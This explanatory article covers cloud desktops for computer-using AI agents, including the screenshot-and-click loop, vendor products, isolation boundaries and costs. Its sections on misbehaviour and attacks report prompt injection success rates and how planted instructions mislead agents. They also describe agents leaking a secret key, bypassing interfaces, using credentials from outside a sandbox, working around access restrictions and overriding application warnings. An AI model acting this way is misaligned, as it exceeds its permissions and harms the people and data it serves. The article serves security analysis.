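# Cloud computers for AI agents: isolation, identity, permissions and oversight

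## How an AI agent operates a computer through its screen

A computer-using agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical interface. It receives pictures of a screen and responds with clicks and keystrokes. The agent relies on a model, a large neural network that takes in a screenshot and an instruction such as "refill this prescription" and produces the next action as text. A separate program, the orchestrator, sends the model screenshots and relays its chosen actions to the computer. In 2026 Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, began selling desktops that run in their data centres and are used by agents instead of people. Both companies have published a good deal about how they designed these products, but a design document cannot show that a safeguard holds under attack.

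### One task, five cycles

AWS's *Modernize your workflows*, the post that announced its agent desktops, shows an agent refilling a prescription in a sample pharmacy program. The agent looks up the patient, searches for the drug, places the order and confirms the refill. The steps below break a similar task into single exchanges. The buttons and positions are invented, but the exchanges follow the format in Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the manual for controlling a screen with its Claude models.

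1. The orchestrator sends the model the instruction, a list of available actions and a screenshot of the program's main window, 1280 pixels wide and 720 high. The model requests a left click at (410, 96), where the picture shows a search box. The orchestrator performs the click and takes a new screenshot, in which a text cursor stands in the box.
2. The model requests the patient's name as typed text, then the Enter key. The next screenshot shows the patient's record.
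3. The model requests a click on a button labelled "New refill". A blank form opens.
4. The model requests a click in the drug field, the name of the drug, the Tab key and a quantity. The lettering is small, so it also requests a zoom, which returns one region of the screen at full resolution.
5. The model requests a click on "Submit". The screenshot that comes back shows a confirmation number. The model now returns ordinary text with no action in it, and the orchestrator treats this as the end of the task.

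In the fourth step the model puts several actions in one reply, which Anthropic calls a batch. The orchestrator has to run them in order and stop at the first failure, because typed text goes into whatever field the preceding click selected. The orchestrator then reports which action failed and marks the later ones as not executed, and the model plans again from there.

The model gives click coordinates in pixels from the top left corner of the screenshot, which may differ in size from the screen. In Anthropic's sample code, the display is 1512 by 982 pixels, about 1.48 million in total, but the screenshot is limited to 1.15 million. The orchestrator multiplies each side by the square root of 1.15/1.48, or about 0.88, and sends a screenshot of roughly 1330 by 864. When the model requests a click at (665, 432), the orchestrator divides both numbers by 0.88 and clicks near (756, 491) on the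 display. If a developer forgets the division, clicks will land too far up and to the left.

The model works from still screenshots, and a window can change between them. A slow program may also still be loading when the orchestrator captures the screen, so Anthropic's sample code waits half a second after a click, and the model can request a longer pause. The new screenshot is the model's only evidence that an action worked. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes a step succeeded without checking, and suggests explicitly instructing it to take a screenshot after each step and evaluate the result. As a safeguard, the sample loop stops after ten rounds even if the task is unfinished.

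### Programs without a side door

An application programming interface (API) would make most of this unnecessary. An API is a set of named operations that one program offers to other programs, with a fixed type for each piece of information. Through an API, the whole refill might take one request, say *create_refill*, with a patient number, a drug code and the quantity 30. If the patient number were missing, the program would return an error identifying the missing field. A click at (640, 655) has no named fields for the program to check. The pharmacy program receives the same kind of mouse event whether the model has found "Submit" or mistaken "Cancel" for it, and if a pop-up has covered the button since the last screenshot, the click hits the pop-up. Even with an API, the model can still send a well-formed request for the wrong drug.

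Vendors treat the screen as the second choice. When AWS made its agent desktops generally available, it added a way for agents to call an application's tools directly. AWS says this improves accuracy and reduces delay and cost (*Announcing general availability of Amazon WorkSpaces for AI agents*, 2026). According to its product page, agents use purpose-built tools where these exist and the screen only when necessary. Browser agents take a middle course by combining an image of the screen with the web page's underlying structure. Microsoft explains that this helps them work out where they can click, but they can control only the browser.

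That leaves desktop programs with no usable API, and it is hard to say how many there are. Citing a 2024 report by Gartner, a market-research firm, AWS says that 75% of organizations still depend on older applications without modern APIs, and that 71% of the Fortune 500 keep critical processes on mainframes that give other programs no adequate access. Mainframes are the large central computers on which many banks and insurers process transactions. AWS doesn't give the report's title or link to it, and the figures help justify a product that AWS sells.

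Another reason to be wary of the 71% is that the same number circulated years earlier with a different meaning. Precisely (2021), a data-software company, gave it as the share of Fortune 500 companies that use mainframes, and Mullins Consulting's *The Mainframe is Alive and Well* attributes that figure to resources cited by IBM, which makes the machines. Gartner may have measured the lack of programmatic access to mainframes and happened to get the same percentage, or someone may have relabeled an old count of mainframe users before it reached AWS's post. Without the report itself, the number should carry little weight.

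The general claim holds without it. Microsoft's *Windows 365 at Ignite 2026* (2026) also says that critical work happens in applications that often have no API, though Microsoft too has a product to sell. AWS plausibly explains that companies keep such software because years of customization, undocumented logic and strict compliance rules make it risky to abandon and expensive to modernize. Businesses were also automating work through the screen well before AI models could read screens.

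Robotic process automation (RPA) is an earlier way to operate programs through the screen, and it is still in use. An RPA script follows fixed steps in order. It finds each element on the screen by its coordinates or by a selector, which is a rule such as "the button labelled Submit in the window titled Refill". According to Microsoft, the script breaks when the application changes. For example, if the maker of a pharmacy program relabels "Submit" as "Place order", the selector matches nothing and the script fails, but an AI model looking at the same window may well recognize the new button.

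A script does the same thing every time the same screen appears, but a model might not. Microsoft therefore recommends RPA for stable, high-volume work such as data entry, and computer-using agents for changing layouts, varied inputs and old systems without APIs. For most companies it suggests using both, with scripts doing the routine work and agents handling the exceptions. Microsoft's *Windows 365 for Agents* (2026) makes the broader claim that agents adapt to a changed interface without breaking the workflow, but offers no measurements to support it. Anthropic warns in its manual that Claude may get coordinates wrong and may be less reliable in niche applications. Heavily customized back-office programs fall into that category.

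### The machine under the screen

The pharmacy program could run on an employee's laptop, with the agent using the employee's mouse pointer. The alternatives rely on a few ideas that are older than AI agents.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. It gives programs what looks like an ordinary processor, memory and disk, although many virtual machines may share the same physical hardware. Software called a hypervisor runs the virtual machines and keeps them apart. A container is a lighter alternative, an isolated set of processes that shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices. Anthropic's reference set-up uses a container that runs a small Linux desktop, a browser and office programs on a virtual display, which needs no monitor.

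A cloud desktop is a virtual machine with a full graphical desktop, hosted by a provider and reached over a network. Companies already rent them for employees. AWS sells them as WorkSpaces, and Microsoft calls its Windows version a Cloud PC. Microsoft's Cloud PCs for agents run on the same kind of virtual machine as those for people.

The orchestrator then needs a way to send clicks to a desktop that may be in another country. AWS and Microsoft both use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which an agent discovers and calls tools. In AWS's *Overview*, the agent proves its identity, opens a session, retrieves a list of tools, calls them to move the mouse, type or take a screenshot, and ends the session when the task is done. Microsoft's *W365 for Agents API overview* describes much the same sequence, with tools that also manage windows and run commands. Because the standard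 is open, a developer can connect an existing agent without writing an adapter for each desktop.

MCP can blur the contrast between APIs and screens, because an MCP call is a named request with typed contents. But a call to a tool named *click* that takes two whole numbers specifies where on the screen to click, not what the click will do. MCP could also carry a call to *create_refill*, if somebody had built that tool. Whether an agent is working through an API or through the screen depends on what the tool does when it is called.

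### Where the model sits

The model usually runs outside the computer it operates. According to Anthropic, Claude never connects to the desktop directly; the developer's application receives each request, carries it out on the machine and returns the result. In Microsoft's design, an "agentic app" holds the model and the orchestrator, and a relay carries their actions to a small client program inside the virtual machine. According to AWS's *Amazon WorkSpaces now lets AI agents operate desktop applications (Preview)* (2026), customers can run the agent in the cloud, on their own premises or across both. AWS describes the service as "bring-your-own-agent". A single prescription refill could therefore involve a model on an AI company's servers, an orchestrator on the pharmacy's own server and a desktop in an AWS data centre.

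Isolating the desktop does not isolate the model or the orchestrator. Every screenshot still leaves the desktop and goes to the model, including any patient's name on the screen. The orchestrator keeps a record of the conversation, and wiping the desktop does not by itself erase it. The orchestrator may also give the model tools unrelated to the desktop. In the first example in its manual, Anthropic supplies a command line and a text editor alongside screen control, and the developer decides where the command line and editor run.

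In a prompt injection attack, someone plants an instruction where the model will read it, such as the notes field of a patient's record. The instruction reaches the model in a screenshot. If the model follows it, isolating the desktop may not contain the attack, because the model can also act through anything else the orchestrator has connected, such as an e-mail account.

### From a beta feature to a product

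Cloud desktops existed before the agents that now use them. Microsoft introduced Windows 365, its service for people, in 2021, but agents also needed a model that could locate points on a screen. On 22 October 2024 the software developer Simon Willison reported that Anthropic's new Claude 3.5 Sonnet could return the coordinates of points in a screenshot, which earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not do. He also reported that Anthropic had supplied a ready-made tool for operating a computer with the model. Versions of that tool dated January and November 2025 followed, both in beta. Microsoft announced Windows 365 for Agents at Ignite 2025, its annual conference. Neowin's *Microsoft announces a new version of Windows 365 Cloud PCs* (2025) reported that the intended uses included running old business applications that work only on Windows. A post that Microsoft (2025) updated on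 1 December invited developers to register for the preview. Microsoft (2026) still listed the product as a preview on 1 May 2026, and AWS opened its own preview four days later. Windows 365 for Agents became generally available in the week of 1 June, according to Microsoft (2026), and the AWS product did so on 30 June. The next version of Anthropic's tool, dated 1 August 2026, was no longer in beta. On 17 November Microsoft announced a preview that lets agents on Cloud PCs reach applications on a company's own premises, and a private preview of Cloud PCs that persist for long-running work.

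## Why give the agent a separate machine

Nothing in the loop of screenshots and clicks requires a second computer. The pharmacy agent could work on an employee's laptop, in the windows she already has open, and the company would save the rent of a cloud desktop. The case for paying that rent has four premises:

1. A desktop session has one pointer, one keyboard focus and one clipboard, so an agent and a person who share it disturb each other.
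2. A program in a logged-in session can reach whatever the logged-in user can reach.
3. The agent makes mistakes, and text that it reads can mislead it.
4. A separate machine reduces the resulting harm at an acceptable cost.

Few people would dispute the premises about sharing and reach, which describe how desktop operating systems work. How often agents go wrong must be measured, and the rate changes with each new model. The claim about cost is the easiest to challenge, because several cheaper arrangements also reduce the harm.

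### Sharing a pointer

Logging in to a computer opens a desktop session, a set of windows, one of which has the keyboard focus and receives whatever anyone types. Suppose the agent shares the employee's session, has clicked the quantity field of the refill form, and is about to type "30". If the employee clicks on a half-written e-mail at that moment, the 30 goes into the e-mail. If she copies a phone number just after the agent has copied a drug code, the agent pastes the phone number into the drug field.

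An employee who shares a computer with an agent can also make it misclick just by changing the screen after it takes a screenshot. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark that tests computer-using agents on a fixed set of tasks, includes a hotel-booking page with a moving pop-up, and agents clicked where its close button had been. Dragging a window across the screen would cause the same mistake.

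Taking turns on one computer is a poor solution because an agent can occupy it for longer than most employees would be willing to wait. In a test with simulated delays, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed roughly 40 minutes for each OSWorld 2.0 task, according to a results tracker run by Steel.dev, a company that sells cloud browsers for agents.

These arguments support giving the agent a separate desktop session, but not necessarily a separate machine, because one computer can run two sessions at once, each with its own windows and pointer. Even on a cloud desktop, two agents that share a session would disturb each other just as an agent and a person do.

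### What a logged-in session can reach

Operating systems attach permissions to accounts, so a click from the orchestrator has the same powers as a click from the employee. A program in her session can open any file she can. Her browser may still be logged in to her e-mail, the payroll site and the company's bank, none of which is needed for the refill. Her laptop can also expose private material by accident, because a chat message that pops up on the screen will be included in the next screenshot sent to the model.

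This matters more because agents often go beyond the windows their task requires. XLANG Lab examined 216 runs, one by GPT-5.5 and one by Claude Opus 4.7 on each of 108 benchmark tasks. Agents extracted hidden data from an application in about 14% of tasks and bypassed the visible interface in about 33%, for example by using the browser's programming functions to read information they should have gathered from the page. In one run, an agent published a code repository on GitLab, a code-sharing site, including a secret key from a configuration file. The agent needed access to the folder containing that file, but nobody had asked it to publish the key.

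Anthropic has tested more directly whether its models use access they happen to find. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a trial with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a restricted environment meant to confine the model. Most scenarios had no solution inside the sandbox. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside it in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Ordinary office work seldom offers such a strong incentive to overstep, so these rates are a poor guide to how a model would handle a prescription refill, but they show how much models can differ. Anthropic adds that Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models, apart from Fable 5.2, and that this makes its behaviour outside tests harder to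 predict.

A separate machine keeps the agent away from the files, saved log-ins and notifications on the employee's laptop. It does not limit what the agent can do on the company's servers if the agent signs in there as the employee. *AWS re:Invent 2026* (Kerravala, 2026) describes an option, added to AWS's agent desktops in November, that gives the agent the signed-in user's directory identity and permissions. With this option, the agent regains much of its access through the user's account.

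### How often agents fail

OSWorld 2.0 was a response to scores on the original OSWorld that had begun to look too high. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeds 83.5% of the time on a checked version of the original. A typical task in that version takes a person about two minutes, while a typical OSWorld 2.0 task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading the company's rules, matching receipts in an e-mail account to charges at a bank, recovering the employee's details from an earlier report and filling in an old-fashioned portal. A new e-mail changes the task halfway through, and the agent has to ask the user about one inconsistency in the evidence.

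Once the agent stops, the benchmark's software checks the final state of the files and websites against an average of about 27 checkpoints per task. Another AI model judges the ones that a program can't check, such as whether an e-mail suits its context, and these make up 11.5% of the total score. XLANG Lab reports two figures, binary accuracy and a partial score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, defines binary accuracy as the percentage of tasks in which every checkpoint passes, and the partial score as the average fraction of checkpoints that the agent satisfies.

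In the June 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, completing 20.6% of tasks and earning a partial score of 54.8%. The partial score can't replace the completion rate. If the expense claim has 27 equally weighted checkpoints and the agent gets only one account code wrong, the finance department would still send the claim back, and the agent would get a binary score of zero but a partial score of 26/27, or 96%.

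The two measures can rank the same systems differently. GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 when both could batch their actions (49.5% against 48.9%), but it finished fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%). In Steel.dev's tracker, Claude Sonnet 4.6's partial score rose from 33.9% to 41.5% when it reasoned at greater length, while the share of tasks it completed fell from 9.3% to 8.3%, a difference of one task out of 108.

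By the autumn of 2026 newer systems had done considerably better. These are the highest full-completion figures on the tracker, with the June result for comparison:

| System | Who ran the test | Tasks completed in full | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (June) | XLANG Lab | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Simular Sai | Simular | 28.3% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% |
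| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% |

The rows aren't fully comparable. XLANG Lab changed tasks and grading between its June and August releases, and Anthropic says it made further changes for the Fable 5.1 run. Meta, Simular and Anthropic tested their own systems. Snorkel AI tested other companies' models, but it helped to write the benchmark. OpenAI published only a partial score for GPT-6 Astra, 72.6%, on a subset of tasks that runs offline. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the tests rather than the models, but probably not all of it, because three organisations measured Claude Opus 5 under different conditions and got partial scores between 68% and 71%. In the most favourable row, the system still left 58% of the tasks unfinished.

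How well these numbers apply to the pharmacy depends on how long its tasks take. In the June tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and no plotted model completed any that take longer than 163 minutes. A refill takes a minute or two and is more like the tasks in the original OSWorld. Opus 4.8 fails about one in six of those, which is still a lot for a pharmacy.

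Many failures only waste time. If an agent stops halfway and reports that it is stuck, an employee can finish the job. But agents often carry on. XLANG Lab found that they guessed when they should have asked the user, missed messages that arrived during the task and submitted forms without checking them. They spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing errors. One agent saw that about 398 megabytes of disk space remained, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway and filled the disk. Another forced LibreOffice, an office suite, to close several times and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. On an employee's laptop, these actions could destroy a day's work. On a cloud desktop that holds nothing else, a reset would undo the damage, although it could not recall a secret key that an agent had published.

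Agents have also made mistakes on live systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and others in which it worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic reports minimal real-world impact but gives no rate, so the cases show only that such errors happen outside benchmarks.

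### How often planted text misleads them

Even an agent that never made a mistake of its own could fall for a prompt injection. Researchers measure this weakness by planting instructions in test material and counting how often the agent follows them. The result depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets and whether the developer has added safeguards around the model, such as a filter for suspicious text.

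In a test of browser agents built on its 2025 models, Anthropic let an attacker that adapted to the agent's responses make 100 attempts in each environment. Without safeguards, 8.0% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 and 13.8% of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded. Anthropic's older safeguards lowered the rate for Opus 4.5 only to 7.6%. Improved safeguards lowered it to 1.4%, and the rate for Sonnet 4.5 to 1.9%. Each rate is based on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts.

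Gray Swan, a security firm, found the same Opus 4.5 much easier to mislead. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single very strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and 100 attempts 63%. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed about 38% of the time (1 − 0.953¹⁰) and 100 attempts about 99%. The measured rate at 100 attempts is far lower, which suggests that how easily an attack succeeds varies widely by situation, and that in some, repeating it almost never helps. The success rate against some competing models reached 92%.

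The most worrying figures are for agents that work through a graphical interface. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's February 2026 document on Claude Opus 4.6, reports that a single attack on such an agent succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had risen to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a constrained coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts. A pharmacy's agent could face repeated attacks because anyone who can write in a field it reads can try again with every refill, though they can't see directly how each attempt went.

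Newer models appear to resist prompt injection much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a general test by Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

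Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but it doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the rate could still be as high as 2.3% at the 95% confidence level, and attackers don't choose their methods at random. The test was also limited to browsers. Opus 4.6 had a perfect record in one setting and a poor one in another, so a good score in a browser is weak evidence that a model will resist attacks when it uses a Windows program on a cloud desktop. Anthropic supplied most of these figures about its own models, in some cases with its own safeguards in place. A company that connects a model to a rented desktop through its own orchestrator may not have the same safeguards.

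The Decoder also reports that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that nobody may ever solve prompt injection completely. The premise would still hold even if somebody did, because an agent that ignores every planted instruction can still submit the wrong form.

### Other ways to keep the agent apart

Even if agents make mistakes, a company may not need to rent machines for them. It could instead give the agent a second account on the employee's own PC. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) announced a preview of this approach, called the Windows agent workspace. The agent has its own identity and works in parallel with the employee without disrupting her session, so they don't have to share a mouse pointer. The agent's account can also be set up without access to her files.

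But many useful tasks involve those files. In Microsoft's examples, the agents Manus and Claude fetch documents from the user's PC through a connection to File Explorer, the Windows file manager, once the user consents. This exposes less than a full log-in does, but it gives the agent back some of the employee's access. The two accounts also share an operating system and hardware, so the agent can fill the employee's disk, and it stops if she shuts down the laptop.

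A virtual machine on the laptop would give the agent its own operating system and a stronger barrier than a second account. It would still take memory and processor time from the employee, and would run only while her laptop was on. Microsoft says ad hoc infrastructure, in which it includes local machines, shared virtual machines and unmanaged cloud environments, leaves gaps in identity, policy enforcement and auditing. This is a reason to manage the machine, wherever it is. An IT department could also apply policies and keep logs on local virtual machines, though doing so on hundreds of laptops would be tedious. For a developer trying out one agent, a local virtual machine may be enough.

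For work done entirely on websites, a rented cloud browser with an empty profile offers much of the same separation as a cloud desktop. It holds none of the employee's saved log-ins, and the company has no full Windows installation to maintain. But it can't open the pharmacy's desktop program, so the choice between the two depends mostly on which applications the agent needs.

In late November 2026, AWS also previewed the opposite arrangement, an agent inside each employee's own cloud desktop. As Kerravala describes it, administrators choose which models employees in each role can use, connect approved tools such as GitHub and publish company standards for the agent to follow. The agent runs in a sandbox within the desktop, which keeps it off the employee's laptop but puts it alongside the rest of her work. How much it can access depends on the sandbox and the connected tools. This arrangement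 suits an assistant that helps with whatever she is doing, but an agent that processes refills overnight doesn't need to be near her files.

Kerravala, an industry analyst, argues that a managed desktop is a natural place to govern agents because it already has identity, policy and logging controls. He makes a good case for managed desktops, but not for giving an agent its own, because the same reasoning applies to an agent that shares an employee's desktop.

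Techzine's *AI agents get their own desktop in AWS* reports that AWS also argues for separation, emphasising that agents on their own desktops need no direct access to employees' devices or internal corporate networks. This is true for some tasks, but an old pharmacy program may keep its records in a database on the company's network, and then somebody has to connect the agent's desktop to that database. The programs that justify buying an agent desktop often need this kind of connection, which weakens the argument.

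### The price of using the screen

An agent that uses an API doesn't need a desktop. Reflex's *Computer use is 45x More Expensive Than Structured APIs* tries to measure how much that saves. Reflex, which makes software for building web applications, set up an admin panel for a fictional shop with 900 customers, 600 orders and 324 reviews. It asked each of two agents to find the customer named Smith with the most orders, accept that customer's pending reviews and mark the latest open order as delivered. Both agents used Claude Sonnet 4, but one operated the panel in a browser, using screenshots and clicks, while the other called the functions behind the panel's buttons.

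The API agent finished in eight calls. The screen agent accepted one of the four pending reviews and moved on because it never scrolled down to the other three. Reflex then wrote a 14-step walkthrough naming the menus and fields to use, and the screen agent succeeded in all three runs with it. Those runs averaged about 17 minutes and 551,000 input tokens, the units of text and image that AI companies charge for. The API agent averaged 20 seconds and 12,151 input tokens over five runs. The screen agent therefore used about 45 times as many input tokens, which is the figure in the title.

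The multiple is imprecise because there were only three screen runs, which used between 407,000 and 751,000 tokens, or roughly 33 to 62 times the API figure. Each count covers a whole task with dozens of screenshots, so Techzine overstates the result when it says that a simple interaction with a user interface can take hundreds of thousands of tokens. Reflex's *Browser agent vs API agent benchmark*, the documentation published with the code, cautions against general conclusions from one task in one application. It also states that a person wrote the tools the API agent called, and that the headline count excludes about 529,000 tokens per screen run that the model read from a cache of earlier material.

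Reflex has a commercial interest in the outcome because the API agent's functions came from a plugin in its enterprise product, which generates an API from an application's code. However, the company has published its code and raw results so others can check the work, and AWS agrees that direct tools are cheaper and faster, even though it profits from agent desktops. The direction of the result is therefore believable, but the factor of 45 was measured on only one task with one fairly old model.

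Reflex also predicts that better models will not reduce the number of steps, because the interface determines it. In OSWorld 2.0, however, Claude Opus 4.8 needed an average of 103 rounds per task with batched actions, instead of 190. Its average cost fell only from about $76 to about $72. Reflex may therefore be wrong about steps but right that using the screen will stay expensive.

An API looks like the better choice for a tool that a company builds itself. Reflex accepts that screen agents remain the right option for software that a company can't modify, such as the pharmacy's old program.

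Its comparison doesn't measure the cost of a separate machine, because an agent on the employee's laptop would use just as many tokens as one on a cloud desktop. The cloud desktop adds the cost of rent, licences and staff time for maintenance. Microsoft's preview, for instance, required a paid cloud subscription and licences for both Agent 365, its service for governing agents, and Intune, its device-management service. Even so, $72 would rent an ordinary virtual machine for several days at usual cloud prices. For long tasks like those in OSWorld 2.0, working through the screen probably adds far more to the cost than using a separate machine does. For a two-minute refill, the model costs much less, so whether the separate desktop is worth having may depend on the fixed costs of licences and maintenance.

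## What isolation separates, and how strongly

Microsoft describes its Cloud PC for agents as "fully separate from the user's machine", which covers separation from the employee's laptop. A pharmacy renting such a desktop would also want to know whether another customer on the same server can reach its data, whether one session can read what an earlier session left behind, and where on the internet the machine can send a file. A machine can be well isolated in one of these respects and poorly isolated in another, so calling it "isolated" means little without specifying which two things are kept apart.

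### Four separations

Separating the agent from the user's own device protects her files, saved log-ins and open windows. Many people run agents without this separation. In a survey of 80 people reported in *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), fewer than 40% of the 68 who used AI coding agents ran them in a sandbox. Prasakis recruited respondents through his professional network, a startup community and university forums, and treats the result as anecdotal. Any cloud machine provides this separation, even a badly protected one. Suppose a small hosting company runs the pharmacy's agent in a container next to other customers' containers. The agent can't touch the employee's laptop, but another customer who finds a bug in the shared kernel may be able to read the patients' records.

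Separating customers on the same hardware stops them from reading each other's data. Cloud providers need this separation because they put many customers on one server to keep it busy. A provider can keep customers separate without keeping one customer's sessions separate from each other. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes Lambda, an AWS service that runs short programs called functions on demand. Lambda gives each function its own small virtual machine and reuses it across runs for up to 12 hours. In the paper's example, a function adds one to a counter, and the count keeps rising because the machine keeps its memory between calls. No other customer can see the counter, but if a function handled one patient per call, a careless programmer could let one patient's details into the next patient's record.

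Separating sessions means that no downloaded file, saved password, changed setting or anything else from one run reaches the next. The surest method is a fresh machine for every session, but preparing one takes time, so providers are tempted to reuse old ones. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trains and tests its agents. For very short tasks, the platform reuses ready-made containers, with only a "best-effort" clean-up after each task. A pharmacy that used a new desktop for every refill would get perfect separation between sessions, but if that desktop had open internet access, the agent could still upload the patient list before the session ended.

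Separating the machine from the network limits which other computers it can contact. If an employee blocks internet access but runs the agent on her own laptop, the agent can't leak her documents over the network, but it can still delete them because it isn't separated from her device. A cloud desktop can't be entirely offline, because the orchestrator has to send it clicks and receive screenshots. DeepSeek handles a similar need by letting its training servers reach the sandboxes only through a single gateway.

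None of these separations applies to what the model reads. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four widely used open-source agents and found that all four put trusted instructions and untrusted data into the same context, the text the model works from. The four included NemoClaw, which runs an existing agent inside a secured environment.

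### What an attacker has to defeat

The attacker in this comparison may be a person who has got a program running on the machine, or the agent itself. Prasakis assumes that the agent is hostile and fully controls everything inside its sandbox, regardless of whether planted text or its own error made it so. This is a sensible assumption for judging a boundary, because a boundary that depends on the agent's good behaviour adds little protection.

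A separate user account, such as the agent has in the Windows agent workspace, is the lightest of the usual boundaries. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* calls the workspace more efficient than a full virtual machine for common operations. The same Windows kernel checks permissions for both the agent's account and the user's. To reach the user's data from the agent's account, an attacker would need a bug that grants extra rights, or a file that the user has left readable by other accounts. Microsoft (2025) has committed to defending the workspace as a recognised security boundary, which means fixing such bugs, but this commitment is not evidence of how many exist.

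A developer can also confine a single program without giving it a new account. *Sandlock* (2026) presents a Linux tool for this and argues that a container is excessive for a Python program that runs for 50 milliseconds.

Because containers share a kernel, their main protection is a filter on system calls, the requests that a program makes to the kernel. A strict filter leaves an attacker fewer places to look for bugs, but it also breaks ordinary software. Agache and colleagues note that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, whereas a typical installation of Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, needs 224. An attacker has to find a kernel bug that is reachable through the calls the filter allows. *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that a kernel bug exposes every container on that kernel.

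An agent can trigger such a bug by accident. On DeepSeek's platform, an agent ran a routine text search across the whole file system, which triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. DeepSeek runs its containers inside virtual machines, so a second kernel separates them from the physical server. AWS once used a similar arrangement for Lambda, with containers separating each customer's functions from one another and virtual machines separating customers.

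An isolate moves the boundary into the engine that runs a programming language. It is an instance of V8, which runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and many isolates can share one process. Code inside an isolate can use only what the engine provides, so an attacker has to find a flaw in the engine to escape. Cloudflare, which runs websites and applications on servers around the world, has used isolates for its customers' code for about eight years. In *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster*, by Varda, Pai and Gupta, the company concedes that security bugs are more common in V8 than in typical hypervisors. It adds a second sandbox around the isolates, installs V8 fixes within hours and scans code for malicious patterns. These precautions are reasonable, but the post gives no measurements of how well they work. AWS ruled out this kind of boundary for Lambda because customers need to run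 arbitrary Linux programs.

A microVM is a virtual machine with almost all optional parts removed. Firecracker, AWS's open-source software for running them, simulates a disk, a network connection, serial ports and part of a keyboard controller. QEMU, a general-purpose alternative, can simulate more than 40 devices. Firecracker has about 50,000 lines of code and QEMU more than 1.4 million. Both also depend on KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that supports virtual machines, which adds 120,000 lines.

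Code in a microVM can take complete control of the guest kernel without escaping the microVM. To escape, an attacker would need a bug in KVM or Firecracker. A bug in Firecracker alone would leave the attacker in another sandbox, because AWS restricts each Firecracker process to a few files and 24 system calls. Agache and colleagues also cite research that found that only 3% of Linux kernel bugs were in frequently used code, which is the code that virtual machines mostly use, in AWS's experience. This helps explain why agent platforms such as Amazon's AgentCore and E2B, whose servers run agents for many customers, give each agent its own microVM, as *Tide* (2026) finds. On these platforms, the microVM also contains the orchestrator and the agent's files.

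The old pharmacy program needs a full virtual machine, because Firecracker has no video device and can't start Windows without significant changes. Microsoft builds Windows 365 on single virtual machines in its Azure cloud. As with a microVM, an attacker has to defeat the hypervisor, but a full virtual machine usually simulates more devices, which means more code to attack. Huang and colleagues rate microVMs and full virtual machines equally for isolation, one step above containers. They list computer use among the typical jobs for a microVM, but choose full virtual machines for tasks that need a commercial operating system or graphics.

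How the operator configures a boundary can matter as much as its type. In a side-channel attack, a program infers another's secrets from its effects on shared hardware, such as how quickly the processor fetches a piece of data. AWS therefore recommends that microVMs on a public cloud not share files in memory. DeepSeek's microVMs do share them, which cut peak memory use by 40.2% in one test. DeepSeek's agents all work for the same company, so a leak between two of them is probably less serious than one between two AWS customers. A pharmacy on a shared server would want the stricter settings, although it could not easily check that they were in place.

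The boundary types also do not form a strict ranking. Prasakis accepts that containers are weaker than microVMs, but says the comparison is harder for Seatbelt, a macOS feature that restricts programs through rules in the kernel. The answer for Seatbelt depends on the attacker's goal, and he leaves the question open.

### Start-up time and memory

Stronger boundaries generally cost more to run, but the published figures measure different things:

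| Boundary | What an attacker has to defeat | Start-up | Memory | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate account or confined process | The operating system's permission checks | Under 10 ms for a confined process (a design goal) | No second operating system | *Sandlock* |
| Container | The shared kernel | Hundreds of ms | Hundreds of MB in total | Varda and colleagues |
| Isolate | The language engine and any sandbox around it | A few ms | A few MB in total | Varda and colleagues |
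| MicroVM | A small hypervisor | Under 125 ms | About 3 MB on top of the guest's own memory | Agache and colleagues |
| Full virtual machine | A hypervisor, usually with more simulated devices | Typically seconds | About 131 MB on top of the guest's own memory (QEMU) | Agache and colleagues |

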